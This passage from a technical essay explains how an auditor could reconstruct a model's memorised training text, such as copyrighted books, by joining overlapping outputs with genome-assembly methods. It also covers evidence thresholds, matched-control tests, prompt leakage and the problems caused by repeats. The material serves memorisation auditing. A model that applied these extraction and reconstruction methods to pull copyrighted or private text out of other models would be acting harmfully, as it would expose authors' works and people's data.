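An assembler can do much more with exact n-gram counts, as Gallé and Tealdi showed by reconstructing Project Gutenberg books. They represented the n-grams as edges in a graph and looked for the longest passages that occur in every possible Eulerian trail, rather than trying to pick the right trail.

They found these passages with two rules for joining neighbouring edges. Gallé (2017), in *Generation of Textual Documents with Reduced de Bruijn Graphs*, a patent, sets out both. One is a counting argument. Suppose the text passes through a node d times, arriving by a particular edge a times and leaving by a particular edge b times. If a + b is greater than d, some visits must use both edges:

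guaranteed joins = a + b − d

In the Dickens graph, the text passes through "was the" four times, and all four arrivals come from "it was the". Two of the four departures lead to "was the age". Since 4 + 2 − 4 = 2, the phrase "it was the age" must occur at least twice. The same calculation gives one guaranteed "it was the best" and one "it was the worst". The program replaces each such pair of edges with one longer edge and applies the rule again. For the full passage, it ends with four blocks:

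```
it was the best of times it was
it was the worst of times it was
it was the age of wisdom it was
it was the age of foolishness
```

The longest safe pieces have grown from five words to eight, and only the order of the first three blocks remains unknown.

The other rule covers a node that is the only connection between exactly two parts of the graph. If the text can return from one part only once and enter the other only once, the returning edge must come immediately before the entering one. For example, the last two Dickens clauses, taken on their own, both start with "it was", but the "wisdom" clause leads back to those words and the "foolishness" clause leads to the end of the text, so the "wisdom" clause must come first. The counting rule can't establish this order, because the text passes through "it was" twice and uses each edge once, and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

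Gallé and Tealdi proved that applying the rules repeatedly produces a graph that allows exactly the same reconstructions as the original and can't be simplified further. The patent describes a Gutenberg collection of 430 out-of-copyright English books, and experiments in which the program split text into words at white space and used five-word n-grams.

The recovered passages averaged 55 words in the 2015 study. According to the patent, the average length falls as the collection grows, because more phrases then occur in several contexts. The counting rule is less able to join fragments at a phrase that continues in many different ways.

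The same rule helps explain why adding false n-grams is so effective as a defence. Suppose someone adds a fictitious "all was the" and "was the king" to the Dickens table. "Was the" now appears to occur five times in the text. For "it was the best", the calculation becomes 4 + 1 − 5 = 0, so a phrase that was certain is now only possible. Gallé and Tealdi found that a simple language model built from a table with added false n-grams predicted text almost as well as one built from the original table.

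### Why outputs don't provide exact counts

The guarantee behind these passages holds only if the counts come from the complete documents. Overlapping reads count the same words more than once, so "it was the" occurs seven times in the five Dickens reads but only four times in the source. Five of the seven occurrences are followed by another word in the same read (one by "best", one by "worst" and three by "age"), and the other two end reads 1 and 4. The node "was the" therefore has seven arrivals and five departures, so no Eulerian trail exists.

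Genome assemblers can partly correct for this. If reads cover the source fairly evenly, a passage with twice the usual depth probably occurs twice, although Bankevich stresses that such estimates are uncertain. *Making de Bruijn Graphs Eulerian* (Bernardini, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies the related problem of turning an unbalanced graph into one that has an Eulerian trail, but balancing a graph can't recover the true counts. A phrase that appears in 100 language model outputs may occur only once in the source and be easy for the model to produce, so an auditor can't use 100 as the count in the counting rule and treat the result as guaranteed.

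Without reliable counts, a plausible route through the graph may still be wrong. Gallé's patent uses the graph to write new text. The program took 26 books by H. G. Wells, totalling 1.87 million words, and generated 20 pairs of passages of about 100 words by choosing edges at random. One passage in each pair came from the original graph and the other from the version with longer edges. Evaluators, whom the patent does not identify, found the longer-edge passage more coherent in 11 pairs and the original-graph passage more coherent in five, with four ties. Joining longer genuine pieces makes the result read better, but it doesn't show that Wells wrote the pieces in that order.

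### Words, characters or tokens

An assembler can work with any finite set of symbols. Bankevich's definitions apply to any finite alphabet, and Gallé's patent mentions words, characters and amino acids. For model outputs, the choice of symbol affects what counts as a match. Seven words are roughly nine tokens or 37 characters, so a value of k that works for one kind of symbol can't be carried over to another.

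Words are the easiest units to interpret, but the program needs a rule for separating them. If it splits only at white space, as Gallé's did, punctuation stays attached, so "times" with a comma and "times" without one are different symbols, and a single change of punctuation can break an overlap. Characters avoid this problem because a missing comma changes only one symbol among many, but the program has to process several times as many symbols. An overlap measured in characters can also begin or end partway through a word.

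Tokens work well for calculating extraction probabilities but are less suitable for comparing outputs. Many models use different tokens for the same word depending on its capitalisation or whether a space comes before it, and different models divide text differently. Two outputs with identical wording can therefore have different tokens, especially where one of them starts. Converting the outputs to ordinary text before looking for overlaps avoids this.

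The auditor also has to decide how much to normalise the text, for example by removing capitals and punctuation. This helps the program match copies of a passage that are formatted differently, but it can also remove useful differences. If the program had kept the capital in Dickens's opening "It", then "It was the" and "it was the" would have been different reads, and the shortest superstring of the first two clauses would have had the correct 12 words. The order of "best" and "worst" would still have been ambiguous.

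Normalisation can also remove detail from the finished text. The search software that Espiritu and Cash attacked puts everything in lower case, so their reconstructions have no capitals. An auditor can avoid this loss by using normalised text to find the overlaps and building the contig from the original outputs.

### Which method suits model outputs

*Optimal Construction of Hierarchical Overlap Graphs* notes that a de Bruijn graph grows in proportion to the total length of the reads, while an overlap graph can grow with the square of the number of reads. A hierarchical overlap graph also grows only in proportion to the input, because it stores each longest overlap once, even if many pairs of reads share it. The difference in growth may not matter much for an audit. Ten thousand outputs of 200 words contain at most 1.94 million seven-word runs, and an index would eliminate many of the 100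 million possible comparisons between outputs.

Errors affect k-mer methods more than overlap methods. One wrong word changes every k-mer that contains it, up to k of them. A nine-word read has three seven-word runs, and a wrong word in the middle changes all three. An overlap assembler can align the same read with its neighbours and accept the mismatch. This advantage is smaller when error rates are low. The University of Virginia slides give a sequencing error rate of 1% to 5% of positions, but Bankevich reports fewer than one error per 500 letters for some of the latest long reads.

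Cazaux, Sacomoto and Rivals (2016), in *Superstring Graph*, report that geneticists normally used overlap graphs with the first generation of sequencing machines and de Bruijn graphs with the second, which produced millions of short reads. Geneticists returned to overlap graphs when later machines produced much longer reads. Model outputs can also be long, sometimes hundreds of words, and cutting them into runs of five or ten words would discard much of what makes them useful, so overlap methods suit them better, at least as a starting point.

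Bankevich's analysis shows that both kinds of graph misrepresent the reads, which complicates the choice between them. A de Bruijn graph can allow texts that no sequence of overlapping reads supports. For example, the k = 3 graph above contains a route for "the worst of times it was the best of times", although read 3 continues with "age" and no other read supports "best" at that point. A string graph can exclude the correct text because it discards contained reads.

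The proposed solution, a supregraph, allows exactly the texts that chains of overlapping reads can form. A program can build one by starting with a de Bruijn graph and gradually lengthening its nodes where the reads determine which way to continue. The genome assemblers LJA and Verkko already use approximate versions of this process. Bankevich's proofs assume error-free reads, but model outputs often contain invented words, so the guarantee would not apply to them directly. The paper also leaves efficient implementations for later work.

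The warning about contained reads does apply to model outputs. Their lengths vary widely because a model may refuse, stop early or drift from the source, and many short outputs will therefore match part of a longer one. An auditor who uses an overlap assembler should keep these short outputs at least until the program has checked whether any of them bridges a gap.

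## How long must a match be before it counts as evidence?

The overlap assembler in the Dickens example produced the right text only with a minimum overlap of four words. An auditor who joins model outputs also needs a minimum overlap, or joining threshold. This is easily confused with the evidence threshold, which is the shortest match between an output and a source that shows the model memorised the source.

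The evidence threshold depends on how likely the model was to write the words without having memorised them, while the joining threshold depends on whether the shared words could belong to two different passages. If an output ends with "of the people, by the people, for the people", the model has almost certainly memorised those nine words, but they appear in so many speeches and articles that it's hard to tell what comes next. "The Umbrian beekeeper's second violin" has only five words, yet two outputs that share it probably describe the same scene. That wouldn't show that the model memorised the scene, because both prompts might have mentioned the violin.

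### Chance matches in DNA and in language

For random DNA, a safe overlap length is easy to calculate. If DNA's four letters were equally common and each was independent of its neighbours, two unrelated runs of 20 letters would be identical with probability (1/4)²⁰, or about one in a trillion. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, so we would expect only about 0.003 chance matches for a given 20-letter run. This calculation ignores the repeats in real genomes, but it gives a starting point.

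The same calculation for words greatly underestimates how often unrelated texts match. With 50,000 equally common words, two five-word runs would match about once in 3 × 10²³ comparisons, and two unrelated novels would almost never share one. But when Liu and colleagues compared 90 pairs of unrelated books for *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, runs of five or more words that also occurred in the other book covered 0.90% of the text on average, or about 900 words in a book of 100,000.

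Language models share more phrases with books than random text would, because training teaches them to predict likely words. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues argue against comparing a model to a monkey at a typewriter, since a good model that has memorised nothing still writes fluent, grammatical text. If a model gives each correct token of a predictable sentence a probability of 80%, it will produce a particular 10-token run about once in nine attempts and a 50-token run about once in 70,000. Repeated sampling also makes coincidences more likely. A phrase with a 1% chance of appearing in any one output has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 outputs.

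The prompt can also supply the words, a problem known as prompt leakage. This is obvious when someone asks a model to repeat a passage, as in the experiment with OLMo 2 32B Instruct, but other cases are harder to spot. One published method searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a chosen text, and counts the text as memorised if the prompt has fewer tokens than the text. Cooper and colleagues tried it on Llama 2 13B with a slightly relaxed definition of success. It worked for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. The 22-token prompt for Brunson's 23-token remark looked like gibberish but contained several of the remark's words, including "worst" and "scenario".

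### The 50-token convention

Extraction researchers usually guard against coincidental matches by requiring a minimum length. According to Cooper, the standard minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words, reproduced exactly or almost exactly. Researchers would rather miss some memorised text than claim too much, which is a reason to set the minimum high.

The length of a match is only a substitute for how improbable the match would be without memorisation. A copyright notice or a numbered list can run past 50 tokens and still be weak evidence because it is easy to predict, as with the extractable copyright notice in the post-training novel. A much shorter text can be strong evidence if it is hard to predict. A random ten-digit phone number has one chance in 10 billion of being guessed correctly, so a model that produces the right number after a person's name has probably memorised it, unless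 the prompt contained it.

The convention also assumes that a single output contains the whole run. Fifty tokens collected from five outputs are weaker evidence, because the model had many chances to produce each part.

### Testing against matched controls

An auditor can measure predictability directly by scoring the suspected training text and a set of matched controls in the same way. The model can't have memorised the controls, so their scores show how easily it produces text of that kind without memorisation. The score can be the probability that the model produces the passage, or any other number that rises as the passage becomes easier to generate.

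Cooper and colleagues turn this comparison into a test based on ranks. With N controls, the p-value of a passage is:

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the passage) ÷ (N + 1)

Suppose an auditor has 19 controls. The most likely one has a 3% probability of being generated, the next 1%, and the others less. If a suspected passage has a probability of 2%, one control is more likely, so the passage's p-value is (1 + 1) ÷ 20, or 10%. If the passage has a probability of 5%, no control is more likely, so its p-value is 1 ÷ 20, or 5%.

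If the model had never seen the passage, the passage would be like any of the controls. It would be equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it would come first by luck one time in 20. This test doesn't require a theory of how language behaves. But the p-value can't be below 5% with 19 controls, or below 0.02% with 5,000, however high the passage scores.

The team tested the 32-billion-parameter base version of OLMo 2, whose training data is public. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and the end of the model's training data in December 2023, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. The model received 50 tokens of each passage and had to reproduce either the next 10 or the next 50 exactly, using greedy decoding:

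| Target | Training passages reproduced | False-positive floor | Floor as a share of the training rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | about 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | about 5% |

The false-positive floor is the rate at which the same test flags text that the model can't have memorised. For the 10-token targets, the model reproduced 91 controls, so the formula above gives a floor of (1 + 91) ÷ 5,001, or 1.84%. An auditor who tested only the training passages would have attributed all 7.54% to memorisation, although predictability could explain about a quarter of those matches. The test can't identify which ones. For the 50-token targets, the model reproduced only one control, which turned out to contain text from before the cutoff, so the floor of 0.04% is too high.

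Longer targets revealed more memorisation when the researchers used probabilities as scores and allowed about 0.1% false positives, because the controls almost never scored highly on long targets. A 10-token target needed a probability of at least 95% to count, while a 50-token target needed only about one in 112,000. After the researchers subtracted the false-positive rate, 1.06% of the training passages passed with 10-token targets and 2.64% with 50-token targets. Longer targets seem to show less memorisation under greedy decoding because it has no adjustable threshold.

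If the controls are harder to predict than the suspected text, the threshold will be too low and the test will produce too many false positives. An auditor testing a Sherlock Holmes story would have this problem, because Arthur Conan Doyle is dead and there can be no new story of his to use as a control. The auditor would have to use other detective stories and should report that they match the suspected text less closely.

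Contaminated controls cause the opposite error. Newer text often quotes older text, and a model may have memorised the quotation. Of the 5,000 Wikipedia controls, 12 contained text from before the cutoff. Removing them raised the estimate for 50-token targets from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest setting. An auditor should therefore not rely on publication dates alone, but also read the highest-scoring controls and look for earlier copies of their text.

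### Text that a model completes after its removal from training

Even a long match may not show exactly what the model was trained on. Ken Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* by deleting text from the training data and retraining from scratch.

The researchers trained models with the GPT-2 architecture on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They took the first 50 tokens of each training document, prompted the model with 25 of them, and checked whether it produced the other 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 documents. The researchers then deleted every exact copy of those 50-token sequences and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40% of them.

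The researchers also tried stricter filters. The strictest deleted any stretch of training text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with one of the sequences, and only about 1% of the completions survived. Many of the sequences that survived the filters had near-duplicates elsewhere in the data or shared shorter runs with other documents. Others followed a pattern that the model could continue, such as "Part I, Part II, Part III".

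Further training could make a model complete a passage it had never seen whole. One way was to cut the passage into short overlapping pieces, surround each piece with random tokens, and train the model on them. The model could then reproduce the passage in order. A long match in an output therefore does not prove that any one training document contained all the matching text.

Cooper and colleagues reply that Ken Liu and colleagues did not remove near-duplicates from the text they treated as unseen. A model trained on a copy with one changed word has still seen the passage, so completing it is evidence of memorisation rather than a counterexample. They add that one test's failure against one baseline doesn't undermine calibrated claims from another.

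The results largely fit this reply. The fall from 40% to 1% suggests that most of the surviving completions depended on related text in the training data, and Ken Liu and colleagues also suggest near-duplicates as one explanation. Much of the disagreement is about whether a model has "trained on" a text if it saw only a close copy. The targets were also only 25 tokens long, half the conventional minimum. But the experiments limit what an auditor can conclude. A 60-word match with a novel can show that the model memorised those words, but they might have come from the novel, a pirated copy with errors, or a review that quoted it.

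### The dispute over pooled coverage

Xinyue Liu and colleagues counted much shorter matches in their study of 81 copyrighted books, in which models given further training expanded plot summaries into prose. Their coverage figure included every run of at least five words that any output shared with the book, except five-word runs that were also in the prompt.

Cooper objects that a phrase such as "two cups on the table" is too short and too ordinary to show memorisation, and that adding up thousands of such phrases doesn't make the total valid. Some five-word matches contain only four ordinary words, because the program counts "don't" as two. In 24 of the study's 243 combinations of book and model, coverage was 20% to 51% even though no single output contained a run of more than 20 words from the passage its prompt described.

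Cooper could not tell how much of the coverage came from short matches, because the version under review did not report it. The current version does. It assigns each covered word to the longest matching run that contains it:

| Length of run | Further training on another author's books | Further training on the same author's books |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 words | 76.6% | 89.8% |
| 10–19 words | 11.7% | 6.7% |
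| 20–49 words | 6.1% | 1.8% |
| 50 words or more | 5.6% | 1.7% |

Xinyue Liu and colleagues cite the 5.6% as evidence that the coverage does not come from short generic matches. But for the average book, the table supports Cooper. Coverage in the first column averaged 48.5%, so runs of 50 words or more would make up only about 3% of a typical book.

For a few books, however, long runs covered much of the text. In GPT-4o's outputs, runs of at least 50 words covered 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 43.6% each of *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*. These runs are well over the conventional 37 words, so an auditor could discard every short match and still find that the model had memorised much of each book.

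Prompt leakage is harder to rule out. On average, the summaries contained 57% of the names in a passage and about 20% of its words, not counting common ones such as "the". They also described events in their original order. In Cooper's invented example, a summary mentions Frodo, Sam and a trip "down to the marsh", and the model writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", which is also in the book. The summary supplies most of those words, but never five in a row, so the program would remove nothing. For GPT-4o, Cooper found that the released code also instructed the model to use every sentence of the summary in order.

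The current version of the study tests whether summaries with more overlap led to longer matches. Across 73,170 combinations of passage and model, the correlations were close to zero. This makes leakage an unlikely explanation for the long matches. It is weaker evidence against leakage in the short ones, because the researchers compared only the longest match for each passage, and a summary could supply dozens of five-word phrases without changing the length of that match.

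Better evidence against leakage is that 39.9% of GPT-4o's runs of more than 20 words came from a passage of the book other than the one summarised in the prompt. A summary of one scene is unlikely to supply 20 consecutive words from another. This again supports counting long matches as evidence of memorisation, but short matches remain in doubt.

Cooper's remaining objection concerns controls. The study includes several comparisons that help to show how much coverage arises without memorisation:

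| Text compared with the book | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| An unrelated book | 0.9% |
| Outputs prompted with summaries of an unrelated book | 11.1% |
| GPT-4o before further training, with summaries of the right book | 7.4% |
| Models with further training on the same author's books | 35.2% |
| Models with further training on another author's books | 48.5% |

The control that scored 11.1% is the most informative because it includes both the further training and the effect of drawing 100 outputs per passage. It shows that ordinary phrases alone don't explain the results. But its prompts described a different book, so they couldn't reveal the tested book's names and events. GPT-4o without the further training was given the right summaries, but its style differed from that of the books, which would reduce accidental matches.

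Cooper wanted the whole procedure run on books published after the models were trained, using summaries of those books. Xinyue Liu and colleagues do not report such a test among their controls. Another of their experiments suggests that the floor could be higher than 11.1%. GPT-4o still reached 19.4% coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* after further training on machine-written stories instead of real books. Some of that may be real memorisation, because the model had probably seen the novel. GPT-4o reached a much higher 72.3% after further training on another author's real books, but Cooper points out that literary training might also make a model better at turning a summary into book-like prose.

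The study therefore gives strong evidence that the models memorised long passages, including very long ones from some books, but it doesn't establish that they memorised 48.5% of an average book. Cooper also doubts that the outputs could replace a book for a reader, and estimates that generating them for 81 books with GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500, or roughly $140 per book.

### When matches merge into longer blocks

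Pooling can also make separate matches look continuous. For GPT-4o, the longest merged block, which can combine matches from different outputs, was often much longer than the longest run in any one output:

| Book | Coverage | Longest merged block | Longest run in one output | Separate runs over 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | 91.9% | 1,785 words | 394 words | 249 |
| *Between the World and Me* | 53.8% | 1,668 words | 354 words | 106 |
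| *The Client* | 47.2% | 66 words | 20 words | 0 |
| *The Love Hypothesis* | 43.0% | 53 words | 17 words | 0 |

*Between the World and Me* and *The Client* have similar coverage, but the evidence for memorisation is far stronger for the first. For *The Client*, no output contained more than 20 consecutive words of the passage it was meant to describe, even though a 66-word block appears to easily meet the 50-token convention.

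A block may consist of long runs even when the gap between the two lengths is large. The passages were only 300 to 500 words long and the prompts asked for outputs of the same length, so any block much longer than 500 words had to combine several outputs. In *Coraline*, three-quarters of the covered words belong to runs of at least 50 words, so the book's 1,785-word block probably contains many long runs.

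Two matches can also merge without sharing a word, if one ends at word 200 of the book and the other starts at word 201. An assembler without the book would have no overlap by which to join them.

### Why a short minimum overlap repeats the problem

An assembler requires an overlap, but if the minimum is only a few words, the result has the same weakness as pooled coverage. Cooper gives the example of a book with 300 passages, which would produce 30,000 outputs and about 900 million ordered pairs of outputs. If one unrelated pair in a million happened to have the same five words at the end of the first output and the start of the second, the assembler would find about 900 false links.

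Even when every join is correct, a contig is weaker evidence of memorisation than a run of the same length from a single output. Suppose a model that has not memorised a text still writes a particular 20-word run from it once in every 1,000 outputs, and writes a second 20-word run, overlapping the first by five words, equally often. In 100 independent outputs, each run has nearly a 10% chance of appearing, so the chance of getting both is about 0.9%. If the words are equally predictable throughout, the chance that at least one output contains all 35 words is only about 0.06%. The 35-word contig is therefore about 16 times as likely to appear by chance as the 35-word run.

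An auditor should apply the evidence threshold to individual outputs before joining them, and should not count the length of the joined text towards it. Long memorised runs could then be joined at overlaps shorter than 50 tokens, if the overlaps were distinctive enough.

Prompt leakage affects joins too. If the summaries of neighbouring scenes both mention the marsh, the two outputs may share a phrase about it that is not in the book. Removing exact five-word runs from the prompts would not prevent this, as Cooper's Frodo example shows.

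### Using a control set to calibrate joins

Matched controls could also help an auditor choose the joining threshold, although this is only a proposal. The auditor would choose passages that the model can't have memorised, prompt it in the same way and as many times as for the suspected text, and run the same assembler. Any link between the outputs would come from common phrases, the model's habits or the prompts, because the outputs share no memorised source.

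For each control passage, the auditor would record the longest overlap between the end of one output and the start of another. Suppose three of 199 control passages have an overlap of at least 12 words. A 12-word overlap in the suspected text would then have a p-value of (1 + 3) ÷ 200, or 2%. The auditor would record only one number per passage because the same output can appear in thousands of pairs, and counting each pair as a separate control would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

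The auditor could score an overlap by how rarely its words occur together in a large collection of ordinary text, as well as by its length. Six unusual words may be a safer overlap than 12 common ones. The audited model's probabilities would be a poor guide to rarity, because the model would give a memorised phrase a high probability however unusual it was.

An assembly also involves many decisions, so a 2% error rate can still produce many errors. If an auditor tested 1,000 unmemorised passages at that rate, about 20 would pass by chance. A stricter standard limits the chance of making even one false claim. Cooper and colleagues calculate that, with 5,000 controls, their own test could keep that chance below 5% for at most 250 passages. By the same formula, 1,000 passages would need 19,999 controls.

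A less strict option is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false claims among those the auditor accepts. That may be good enough for estimating the total amount of memorised text. It is less suitable for a single long contig, where one wrong join can misplace everything after it. If each of 50 joins had an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the whole contig would have only about a 36% chance of being correct.

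These controls can't catch every false join. If a model has memorised two passages that share a phrase, an assembler may join part of one to part of the other, even though every word is genuine. Adding more controls wouldn't reveal this error, because the control outputs contain no memorised passages.

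## What do repeated passages do to a reconstruction?

Repetition can cause an assembler to join the wrong passages even if every output is an exact copy of part of the source. An output that ends inside a repeated passage could be followed by the text after any copy of that passage. If the repeat is longer than the outputs, no minimum overlap is enough to distinguish the copies.

### When two texts leave the same fragments

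Suppose that X and Y are passages that each occur twice in a source, while the other letters stand for passages that occur once. No output is long enough to contain all of X or Y with some text on both sides. These two texts then leave the same fragments:

```
A-X-B-Y-C-X-D-Y-E
A-X-D-Y-C-X-B-Y-E
```

The second text swaps B and D, but both texts contain the same eight joins: A-X, X-B, B-Y, Y-C, C-X, X-D, D-Y and Y-E. The two texts therefore produce the same set of possible fragments, and an assembler has no basis for choosing between them.

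The first two clauses of *A Tale of Two Cities* have this structure, with "It was the" as X, "of times" as Y, "best" as B, "worst" as D, and the other passages empty. This is why three-word reads could not determine whether "best" or "worst" came first.

Other arrangements are harmless, provided that the assembler knows how many times to use each fragment:

| Source | Other texts with the same fragments |
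|---|---|
| A-X-B-X-C | None |
| A-X-B-Y-C-Y-D-X-E | None |
| A-X-B-X-C-X-D | A-X-C-X-B-X-D |
| A-X-B-Y-C-X-D-Y-E | A-X-D-Y-C-X-B-Y-E |

In the top row, B has to come before C because only B leads back to X. With three copies of X, both B and C lead back to it, so either can come first.

Esko Ukkonen published the general condition in 1992, and Bresler, Bresler and Tse (2013), in *Optimal Assembly for High Throughput Shotgun Sequencing*, extended it to shotgun reads. Two patterns cause trouble: triple repeats, where one passage occurs three times, and interleaved repeats, where the copies of two passages alternate, as in X-Y-X-Y. If no read spans any of the copies involved, another text of the same length explains the reads equally well. The reads therefore need a minimum length:

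minimum read length = longest triple or interleaved repeat + 2

The two extra symbols are those immediately before and after the repeat. For an interleaved pair, only the shorter repeat counts, because resolving one also resolves the other.

In the 24-word Dickens passage, the longest triple or interleaved repeat is "it was the", which has three words, so the formula requires five-word reads. This agrees with the earlier count of possible texts, which fell from six at k = 4 to one at k = 5. The passage also has longer repeats, such as "it was the age of", but they are harmless because they occur only twice and don't alternate with another repeat of that length. The greedy method, which always joins the longest overlap first, is guaranteed to work only if reads span every repeat, even the harmless ones, which here takes seven words.

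In human chromosome 19, the longest interleaved repeat has 2,248 letters and the longest repeat of any kind has 4,092, so the greedy method needs reads almost twice as long as the theoretical minimum. Bresler and colleagues show that when reads are shorter than that minimum, taking more of them doesn't help. Similarly, an auditor can't resolve an interleaved repeat that none of the model's outputs spans, even after sampling the model a million times.

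Above the minimum, the chance of spanning a repeat depends on how much longer the reads are. If reads start at random places, the formula is:

chance that no read spans a given copy = exp(−depth × (read length − repeat length − 1) ÷ read length)

With 200-word outputs and a depth of 10, this gives:

| Length of repeat | Chance that no output spans a given copy |
|---|---|
| 10 words | 0.008% |
| 100 words | 0.7% |
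| 170 words | 23% |
| 199 words or more | 100% |

A line of a refrain is therefore easy to span, but the MIT licence, a software licence of about 170 words, is not. The figures are optimistic for a language model because its outputs don't start at random places. Bresler and colleagues point out that uneven coverage and varying read lengths change the probability of spanning a repeat but not the conditions themselves. They assume the reads contain no errors.

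### Using other clues to choose an order

An auditor may know roughly where some pieces belong, for example because they mention a date or follow a chapter heading. *When is String Reconstruction using de Bruijn Graphs Hard?* studies how much such knowledge helps. Each k-mer has a range of positions where it may occur, and the program has to find a route through the graph that places every k-mer within its range.

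Bals and colleagues proved this problem NP-complete even for an alphabet of two letters. They also studied a version in which each position has a penalty, so that the program can look for the best text instead of any permissible one. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a penalty within any fixed multiple of the lowest possible. An approximate method could still do well on ordinary prose, because the proof uses cases where the lowest penalty is zero. Any multiple of zero is also zero, so in those cases an approximate answer would have to be perfect.

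Precise clues make the problem much easier. If no k-mer has a range wider than w positions, the part of the running time that grows fastest is:

2 to the power of w × (log₂ w + 1) ÷ (k − 1)

For k = 10 and a range of 20 positions, the formula gives about 3,600, which a computer can handle easily. If the auditor knows only that a piece comes from a particular 5,000-word chapter, it gives a number with more than 2,200 digits. This is an upper limit, and a chapter with only three ambiguous joins would still be easy to reconstruct by trying every order. But a clue has to be quite specific to guarantee a quick answer.

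Bals and colleagues can also count the best-scoring texts in about the same time as it takes to find one. An auditor should prefer the count, because if 500 texts are equally good, finding one of them reveals very little about the order.

### Where real text repeats itself

Some repeats are stylistic, such as a song's refrain, a phrase repeated through a speech, or a character's catchphrase in a novel. Most are short enough for an output of a few hundred words to include the whole repeat and the text on either side. They can still lead an auditor to join the wrong passages if the minimum overlap is based on how rare a phrase is in ordinary text, because a refrain can be very rare elsewhere but occur three times in the same book.

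Boilerplate is longer and more common. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found many examples, especially licences, in the text that a partly trained one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model had memorised. Emails share headers, disclaimers and forwarded messages. Wikipedia's articles on French communes follow a template in which little changes except the name and a few facts.

Developers remove many duplicates before training, but plenty remain. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) found over 700,000 sequences that each occurred at least 1,000 times in SlimPajama, a training dataset of 627 billion tokens. Its creators had already removed near-identical documents, almost half of the original data, but documents that differ as a whole can still share long passages.

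Different works can also share passages, such as quotations and licences. If one document reads A-X-B and another reads C-X-D, the fragments fit A-X-D and C-X-B just as well. A passage repeated within one book may be harmless, but one shared by two books can mislead an assembler even if each contains it only once. For example, if a review quotes a paragraph of a novel, the assembler can follow the novel up to that paragraph and then continue with the text of the review.

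### Why memorised text is more repetitive

A model trains on a duplicated passage more than once, so it is more likely to reproduce that passage in its outputs. An auditor who collects memorised passages is therefore likely to find more repeats than in a random sample of the training data. These repeats also create ambiguous joins between overlapping outputs.

Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, measured the connection between repetition and memorisation. They gave Pythia 1.4B, a small open model, further training on a million short sequences from each of six collections, one of them made up of old books. They then ran the usual 50-token test of memorisation on each sequence. They matched each memorised sequence with unmemorised ones that had looked about equally easy to learn beforehand. For each sequence, they counted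 how often the eight-token runs in the 50-token target occurred elsewhere in the training data.

In the largest group of memorised sequences from the books, the runs in a typical target occurred about 1,400 times elsewhere, compared with 23 times for sequences the model had not memorised. In a de Bruijn graph with short k-mers, each of these other occurrences could add a branch.

Emails were an exception. In most groups, memorised emails shared fewer eight-token runs with the rest of the data than unmemorised ones did, probably because headers and disclaimers are common in both. With 32-token runs, the memorised emails again had more in common with other text.

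Even memorised passages that seem rare may have copies in the training data. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) examined sequences that a 6.9-billion-parameter model appeared to have memorised after very few exposures. Exact string matching had missed copies of some sequences. The model could already produce other sequences before it reached them in training, so it had not memorised them from those documents.

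Duplication doesn't always lead to extraction, though. *Apertus* (2025) describes two models trained with Goldfish Loss, a method that leaves some tokens out of the loss calculation. Their training data included passages from Project Gutenberg planted up to 128 times each, but neither model reproduced them, even after prompts of up to 5,000 tokens. An audit of such a model would have little text to assemble, even if the training data were highly repetitive.

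### Editions, near-copies and the missing original

A book with several editions causes a problem that geneticists also have. People inherit one set of chromosomes from each parent, and the two versions, called haplotypes, are nearly identical. A sample of bacteria may likewise contain several closely related strains. In an assembly graph, each difference appears as a place where the path splits in two and soon joins up again:

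```
              /- Mom -\                  /- first excuse --\
... said his <         > ... Hagrid had <                   > ...
              \- Mum -/                  \- second excuse -/
```

Where versions of a text differ at several points, the assembler can recover both wordings at each point, but it also has to determine which wordings belong together. Linking the wordings at two points requires an output that covers both points. If the points are 500 words apart and each output is 200 words long, no output will cover both. Ten such points, with two wordings each, allow 1,024 combinations, and a publisher will have printed only a few of them.

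Choosing the more common wording at each point doesn't solve this. A model might output the American spelling more often in chapter 1, because more websites quote it, and the British spelling more often in chapter 7. The resulting text would contain only genuine words in the right order but match no edition.

The model itself may also have mixed the versions during training. Shilov and colleagues tested how much a near-copy, which they call a fuzzy duplicate, strengthens a model's memory of the original. They made up 100-token passages, added altered copies of each to the training data, and gave several small models further training. To measure memorisation, they checked how reliably the probabilities from a model distinguished passages it had seen from passages it had not. They then worked out how many exact copies would have had the same effect. These are the results for GPT-Neo 1.3B:

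| Change made to each near-copy | Value in exact copies |
|---|---|
| 10 of the 100 tokens replaced | 0.65 |
| 50 of the 100 tokens replaced | 0.19 |
| One random token inserted between 20-token pieces | 0.83 |
| Ten random tokens inserted between 20-token pieces | 0.70 |
| 20-token pieces scattered across the training data | 0.48 |
| Paraphrased by GPT-4o | 0.34 |

Two near-copies with 10 tokens replaced are therefore worth more than one exact copy. The scattered pieces are especially relevant to assembly because they are worth almost half an exact copy even though they never appear together. The model may not have learned to join them, since knowing each piece separately would also raise the score. The higher values for pieces separated by a few random tokens are better evidence that the model connects text across gaps.

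The experiments used small models and invented passages, but real training data also contains many near-copies. In SlimPajama, a sequence with 1,000 exact copies had on average about 4,000 more that differed by at most 14 edits. Deleting exact repeats of 50 tokens, a common precaution, would still leave many of the less similar copies. An earlier paper, *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024), found that almost 30% of the repeated sequences in its sample from the Pile, another widely used collection, had a near-copy with at most four of the 100 tokens changed.

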